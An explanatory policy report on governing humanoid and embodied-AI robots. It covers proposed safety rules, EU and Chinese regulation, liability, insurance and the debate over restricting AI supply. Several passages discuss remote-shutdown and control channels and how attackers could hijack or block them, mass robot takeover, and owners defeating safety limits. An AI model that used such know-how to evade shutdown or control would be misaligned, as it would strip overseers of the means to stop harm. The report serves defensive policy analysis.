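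| Rule | Who must comply | Could an owner undo it? | Would it work on the installed base? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AGI in a robot's controller | Makers and software developers | Yes, if the robot accepts other software | Only for future updates |
| No AGI building or downloading controllers without human approval | AI developers and users | Yes, in private | Yes, for new software |
| No wireless reception except from authorised sources | Makers | Yes, by altering the robot | Partly, through an update |
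| Limits on speed, range of motion and force | Makers | Yes, if software sets the limit | Through an update |
| Updates only by wire at authorised charging stations | Makers and station operators | Yes, by altering the robot | Rarely, because the stations do not exist |
| A secure wireless channel for authorised human control | Makers and operators | Yes | Only if the robot has a suitable radio |
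| A receiver for keep-away signals | Makers, and sites that send the signals | Yes | Only with an update or added receiver |
| A receiver and safe procedure for remote shutdown | Makers and operators | Yes | Only with an update or added receiver |
| A beacon giving location and status | Makers and operators | Yes, but others may notice | Yes, if owners attach one |

Most of these rules protect honest owners from hijackers, so those owners have little reason to undo them, just as copier owners have little reason to disable banknote detection. The exception is the limit on speed and force, which many owners would want to remove, as with emissions controls on diesel vehicles. A weak motor is harder to get around than a software setting, but the maker has to choose it before building the robot.

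If robots receive software updates by wire while they charge, they are at rest when their software changes, hackers have fewer ways to insert malicious code, and owners will update them regularly because they have to charge them. But a government that suddenly banned wireless updates would leave existing robots without security fixes. An attacker who compromised the charging stations could also reach every robot that used them.

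The ban on AGI in controllers would need a test that separates AGI from narrower models. Separating them will be difficult because developers already design robot foundation models to handle as many tasks as possible. Vermeer and colleagues would allow an AGI system to produce a narrower controller for the robot. An owner could still use a general model on a separate computer to send the robot instructions, unless the wireless rule treated that computer as an unauthorised source.

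Vermeer and colleagues acknowledged that bans would be difficult to verify. They expected malicious people to build robots that broke the rules, and some legitimate companies to follow the wording of a ban while defeating its purpose. They also thought inspections would be hard to scale to so many robots.

Random inspections could at least reveal how common a problem was. If owners had altered 1% of robots, checking 300 at random would give a 95% chance of finding at least one. But in a country with a million robots, nearly all of the 10,000 altered ones would still be in use.

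### Why remote shutdown is also a target

A channel for stopping thousands of robots at once would be very useful if hackers took them over, but an attacker could also use it to halt a country's warehouses or hospital deliveries. Hackers have already misused this kind of channel on simpler devices. In February 2022, attackers broke into the management network of the satellite company Viasat and sent commands that disabled tens of thousands of modems across Europe.

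The damage an attacker could do depends partly on what the channel controls. An attacker who took over the paper's shutdown channel could stop robots. The paper's proposed channel for human control is more dangerous, because the steering that lets an authority move a malfunctioning robot away from a hazard would also let an attacker move a robot towards one. Even stopping a robot can cause harm if it is lifting a patient, so Vermeer and colleagues proposed an order of priorities for shutdown: avoid people, then avoid critical infrastructure, then go to a safe place.

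Designers also have to decide whether a robot keeps working when it loses the signal. If it works until it receives a stop command, an attacker can keep it going by blocking the command. If it works only while it receives regular permission, an attacker or an ordinary network failure can stop it by interrupting the permission. A hospital would probably prefer the first design for a robot that supports patients, while the second might suit a robot that handles explosives.

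Dividing robots into groups, each with its own secret key, limits the damage from a stolen key. If one million robots share a single key, anyone who steals it can stop them all. If they are divided into 100 equal groups, one stolen key stops 10,000. But the authority then needs all 100 keys to stop every robot in an emergency, and if the authority stores them in one place, a thief may be able to steal them all at once.

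A stop button on the robot's body avoids the problem, because an attacker would have to reach each robot in person. A bystander could press it in an emergency, but it could not stop thousands of robots at once.

Remote shutdown mainly defends against the hijacking of honest people's robots, because a malicious owner could remove the receiver or switch off the radio.

### Testing robots before sale

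Perlo and colleagues made broader proposals. Governments would require robots that use embodied AI to pass safety tests before the public could use them, with easier tests for a children's toy than for a self-driving limousine. The maker would publish a "model card" describing how it trained the system, how well the robot did in the tests and where it was designed to work. A government could then make it illegal to use the robot anywhere else, perhaps using an identification broadcast like the one for drones to help enforce the ban.

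Makers would have to comply, and auditors would check that they did. Certification would not normally cover robots that people already own, and an owner who installed a different model would have a robot that nobody had tested. The rule about where a robot may work would apply to the operator, so a government could extend it to older robots.

Perlo and colleagues found few reliable tests for embodied AI. They did not expect consumer safety laboratories, which usually check things like materials and locks, to be able to evaluate a robot that can go anywhere and learn. Some tests would have to be statistical. To be 95% confident that a robot causes fewer than one serious accident per 10,000 hours, a tester needs about 30,000 hours of operation without one. A hundred robots running day and night could complete those hours in under two weeks, but a major software update could change the robot's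 behaviour, and the tester might have to start again.

At a summit in Singapore in May, companies and researchers favoured continuous monitoring over certification alone, according to MLex (2026). The delivery company Grab, for example, tests its robots in simulation, then tries out a few, and keeps monitoring them after deployment. This is practical for a company that runs its own fleet, but a household may not want a maker to monitor a robot that can see into its bedrooms.

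Perlo and colleagues also wanted standards to require a "black box" that records what a robot sensed, and if possible how it reasoned, in the minutes before an accident. They acknowledged that hackers might steal the recordings. They pointed out that EU law is inconsistent about how long to keep such data, because the Machinery Regulation requires a year and the AI Act at least six months.

### Who pays when a robot injures someone

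It is often unclear who is responsible for a robot's actions. Perlo and colleagues asked whether blame should fall on the person who gave the last instruction, the software developer or the original maker, and whether the answer changes when a new AI model runs on an old robot. They suggested that governments name a responsible party in advance. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 does this for self-driving cars by making an "Authorised Self-Driving Entity", typically the maker or fleet operator, legally responsible while the car drives itself.

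The EU's new Product Liability Directive resolves some of these questions for products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. It counts software as a product, and a maker can be liable for a defect it could have fixed with a security update. A business that substantially modifies a product, outside the original maker's control, can become liable as if it were the maker. Robots already on the market stay under the older rules.

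Liability gives makers a reason to fix flaws that cause accidents. It has much less effect on an individual who uses a robot to commit a crime and has no money to pay the victim. Requiring makers to pay for every such crime would compensate victims, but it might drive out companies that sell reprogrammable robots to universities.

### EU rules that already cover robots

The EU's Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, according to Baker McKenzie, a law firm. Machines that go on the EU market before then must meet a 2006 directive. The date has not moved, according to Motion and Mechatronics' *EU Machinery Regulation from 20 January 2027* (2026), even though industry groups asked for a delay to some of the cybersecurity requirements. Their *Joint industry call on cybersecurity and Machinery Regulation* (CECIMO, 2026) argued that the standards explaining those requirements would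 not be ready until late 2026, too late for companies to follow them.

EU-OSHA, the EU's workplace safety agency, explains that the Regulation's duties fall on makers and others in the supply chain, such as importers. The farm machinery association CEMA says in *The new Machinery Regulation is published* that makers must protect a machine's control system from outside interference, identify its key software and keep evidence of changes to it. A remotely controlled machine must not become dangerous if it loses its connection. Perlo and colleagues add that an autonomous machine must not "perform actions beyond its defined task and movement space". This limit is easy to apply to a warehouse robot but awkward to apply to a humanoid whose maker advertises that it can learn any household task.

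Under the Regulation, a business that substantially modifies a machine takes on the maker's duties, but someone who modifies their own machine for private use does not. The Regulation therefore does little about a hobbyist who replaces a robot's software at home.

The Cyber Resilience Act covers products that connect to a network. Since 11 September 2026, makers have had to report certain security flaws and incidents within 24 hours, and most of the Act's other obligations apply from 11 December 2027, according to Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). The reporting duty also covers products sold before the Act, so it is one of the few rules that already apply to robots in use. From December 2027, makers will have to supply security updates for new products, normally for at least five years.

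The EU has postponed parts of its AI Act. KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI* describes amendments published on 24 July 2026 under which the rules for high-risk AI apply from 2 December 2027 for certain listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into products. The requirements for high-risk AI in machines will appear only in the Machinery Regulation. The European Commission must write them in time to apply from August 2028, as the law firm SRD explains in *Digital Omnibus AI*. Until it does, robot makers cannot know exactly what their AI will have to do to comply.

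| EU rule | Applies from | Who must comply | Could an owner undo it? | Installed base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation | 20 January 2027 | Makers, importers, businesses that modify machines | Yes, for private use | Not covered |
| Cyber Resilience Act, reporting | 11 September 2026 | Makers | No, because the duty is the maker's | Covered |
| Cyber Resilience Act, most other duties | 11 December 2027 | Makers, importers and distributors | Owners can decline updates | Covered only after substantial changes |
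| AI requirements for machinery | 2 August 2028 | Not yet settled in detail | Probably, by changing the software | Probably not covered |

Vietnam and South Korea took a similar approach in 2026, bringing in AI laws with stricter duties for riskier uses, according to Freshfields' *Embodied AI decoded #1* (2026). South Korea requires global technology companies that provide high-impact AI services to appoint a local representative, so the government has someone within its legal reach.

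### China's identity codes for humanoids

China is building a national register of humanoid robots. In May 2026 a technical committee of its industry ministry launched a platform that gives each robot a 29-character code. Guangming Daily's *Humanoid Robots Are Getting ID Codes* (2026) explains that the code identifies the country, maker, model and individual robot. Anyone who sees a robot in the street can scan its code with a phone to find out who made it and when.

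*2.8万台机器人有“身份证号”了* (Chen, 2026) describes the accompanying specification. A robot may not leave the factory without a code, and every humanoid sold or used in China must be on the register. A maker that discovers a common safety defect must recall the robots immediately. Repairers need permission to replace key parts, and nobody may refurbish a scrapped robot and put it back on the market. After a key repair, the repairer must also relink the robot to its code and retest it, according to Xinhua.

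These rules are less binding than they sound. The Beijing Municipal Government's *China's First Full-Lifecycle Management Service Platform for Humanoid Robots Launched in Beijing* describes the codes as mandatory, but Guangming Daily reported in June that only "group standards" were in place. Industry bodies issue these standards, and companies adopt them voluntarily. Mandatory versions were still in development.

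Companies have nevertheless used the system widely. By late May the platform had given codes to more than 28,000 robots from over 100 companies, and Unitree had connected all its machines to it. IDC estimates that makers worldwide shipped about 43,000 humanoids between the start of 2025 and the middle of 2026, so the register may include more than half of the recent models produced. It is unclear how many of the robots with codes had reached customers.

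China's government is now moving towards compulsory identification codes for humanoid robots. In August the industry ministry (MIIT) proposed at least 100 standards for humanoids by 2028, including rules for unique identifiers (Xinhua, *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots*, 2026). On 2 December it announced plans for nine mandatory national standards and invited comments until 9 December (MIIT, *关于公开征求《人形机器人 电气安全要求》等9项强制性国家标准制修订计划项目意见的公示*, 2026). One of them, on ethical design, would require each humanoid to have a unique code that nobody can alter, Xinhua reported. It would also require robots to keep reminding people that they are robots, and would ban designs that encourage emotional dependence. The ministry is still consulting on whether to start work on these standards, so the code requirement is not yet in force.

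If China made the code mandatory, nearly all the humanoids sold in the world would be numbered, because Chinese factories make them. Foreign police would need access to the register to make full use of the numbers, and a government that distrusts Chinese robots may not want to depend on a Chinese database.

China has also approved six technical standards for humanoids, which Gasgoo's *Daimon Robotics Participates in Drafting 6 National Standards for Humanoid Robots* (2026) lists under Announcement No. 43 of 2026. According to Beijing Daily, they take effect on 1 April 2027 and suggest a top speed of 0.5 metres per second near people. That is about half the speed of a strolling adult. But RFID World, a trade site, describes the standards as recommended, so makers need not follow them. Most of the figures Beijing Daily reports are minimum abilities, such as moving objects of 15 kg or more.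 The standards therefore encourage more capable robots, whereas the RAND paper's principle of least functionality would give each robot only the strength it needs.

### The case for adapting as capabilities spread

Researchers disagree about how much effort governments should put into restricting the supply of dangerous AI capabilities, a policy called nonproliferation after the nuclear weapons treaties. The alternative is to accept that capabilities will spread and prepare society for them.

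In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), Jamie Bernardi, Gabriel Mukobi and colleagues argued for more preparation because controls on developing and distributing AI become less feasible as the number of developers grows, and also obstruct beneficial uses. Society can also avoid harmful uses, defend against them or remedy the damage. For robots, a law against mounting weapons on them is a way to avoid harm, a strong door is a defence and insurance is a remedy.

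In *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, calls the time before a new capability spreads beyond the leading developers an "adaptation buffer" and wants governments to use it to prepare. Governments would have to monitor more and more people and computers to keep blocking the capability as it became cheaper. For a robot that runs a small model on its own computer, this could eventually mean monitoring what people do at home.

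Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that an AI model often cannot determine what a request is for. The same email might be marketing or part of a fraud, so a filter that checks where the email goes may be a better defence than having the model refuse. They also warned that nonproliferation concentrates AI in a few companies, whose failures then affect everyone. The humanoid market already has this weakness, because a flaw in AgiBot's or Unitree's software could affect a large share of new robots. A market with more makers would be harder to control through suppliers, but a single flaw would do less damage.

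### The case for restricting supply

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued for nonproliferation in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They wanted governments to track AI chips and protect the weights of the most capable models, much as they guard materials for nuclear weapons. Such controls can be worthwhile even if they eventually fail, because delay gives defenders more time, and physical defences are slow to build.

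*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, gives a more general reason to restrict some technologies. If a small group could cheaply kill millions of people, punishment and recovery would not be adequate responses. An engineered pandemic is the usual example, because the first attack could be a global disaster.

Toner would reply to the first argument that the buffer already provides some delay, and that controls become more intrusive the longer a government tries to extend it. Supporters of nonproliferation can answer that governments rarely pay for defences against attacks that have not happened yet, so they may waste the buffer. A licensing rule for a few suppliers could be in place while a city was still discussing its barriers.

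The second argument is much stronger for some uses of robots than for others. A burglary or assault by one robot can be terrible for the victim, but police, courts and hospitals already deal with such crimes. Preventing these crimes by restricting supply would mean keeping robots from almost everyone. If a robot helped someone make a biological weapon, society might not be able to absorb the harm. But the person would also need dangerous knowledge and materials, and a government can restrict those without restricting ordinary robots.

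The damage from a mass takeover of robots might be too great to absorb, but know-your-customer (KYC) checks would not prevent one, because the attacker would use robots that honest people bought. The most useful restrictions would cover access to update systems and to AI models that are very good at hacking. Slower sales would also help by limiting how many robots an attacker could reach, but society would lose the work that the additional robots would have done.

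### Protecting places and people from robots

A strong door or gate works against any robot, including a homemade one. The RAND paper's keep-away signals work only on robots that obey them, so a fuel depot would still need physical barriers and guards. Sites like this could start adding protection now, because most of these measures also work against human intruders. Protecting every shop and home in the same way would be far too expensive.

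Beacons could help guards notice unusual robots, because if almost every legitimate robot broadcast a valid code, a silent one would deserve attention. Suppose 100,000 robots pass a set of protected sites and one of them is dangerous and silent. If 99% of the legitimate robots broadcast properly, guards will also find about 1,000 harmless silent ones. If only 40% do, roughly the share of US drone registrations that listed Remote ID equipment in 2025, they will find about 60,000. Detection therefore depends on getting ordinary owners to comply.

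Insurance would be a practical remedy for accidents. Suppose each robot has a one in 20,000 chance of seriously injuring someone in a given year, and the average claim is $500,000. The expected cost is $25 per robot per year, which the owner of a $4,500 humanoid could afford even if the insurer doubled it to cover overheads. An insurer could charge less for robots with good safety records and require owners to install security updates. It could apply the same terms to older robots if the law required their owners to buy insurance.

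Insurers generally do not cover deliberate harm by the policyholder, and a mass takeover of robots could produce more claims than they could pay. Since 2023, the insurance market Lloyd's of London has required many cyber policies to exclude certain state-backed attacks. A government might have to pay for the largest robot losses itself, as some already do for terrorism.

Police can enforce rules about use without knowing who sold a robot or what software it runs. A city could ban robots from playgrounds, require a responsible operator in crowded places and let officers remove a robot that breaks the rules. These laws would cover old, imported and home-built robots. They would work less well inside private buildings or when the operator is in another country. In one simple case in March, police in Macau took away a humanoid after it startled passers-by, Guangming Daily reported.
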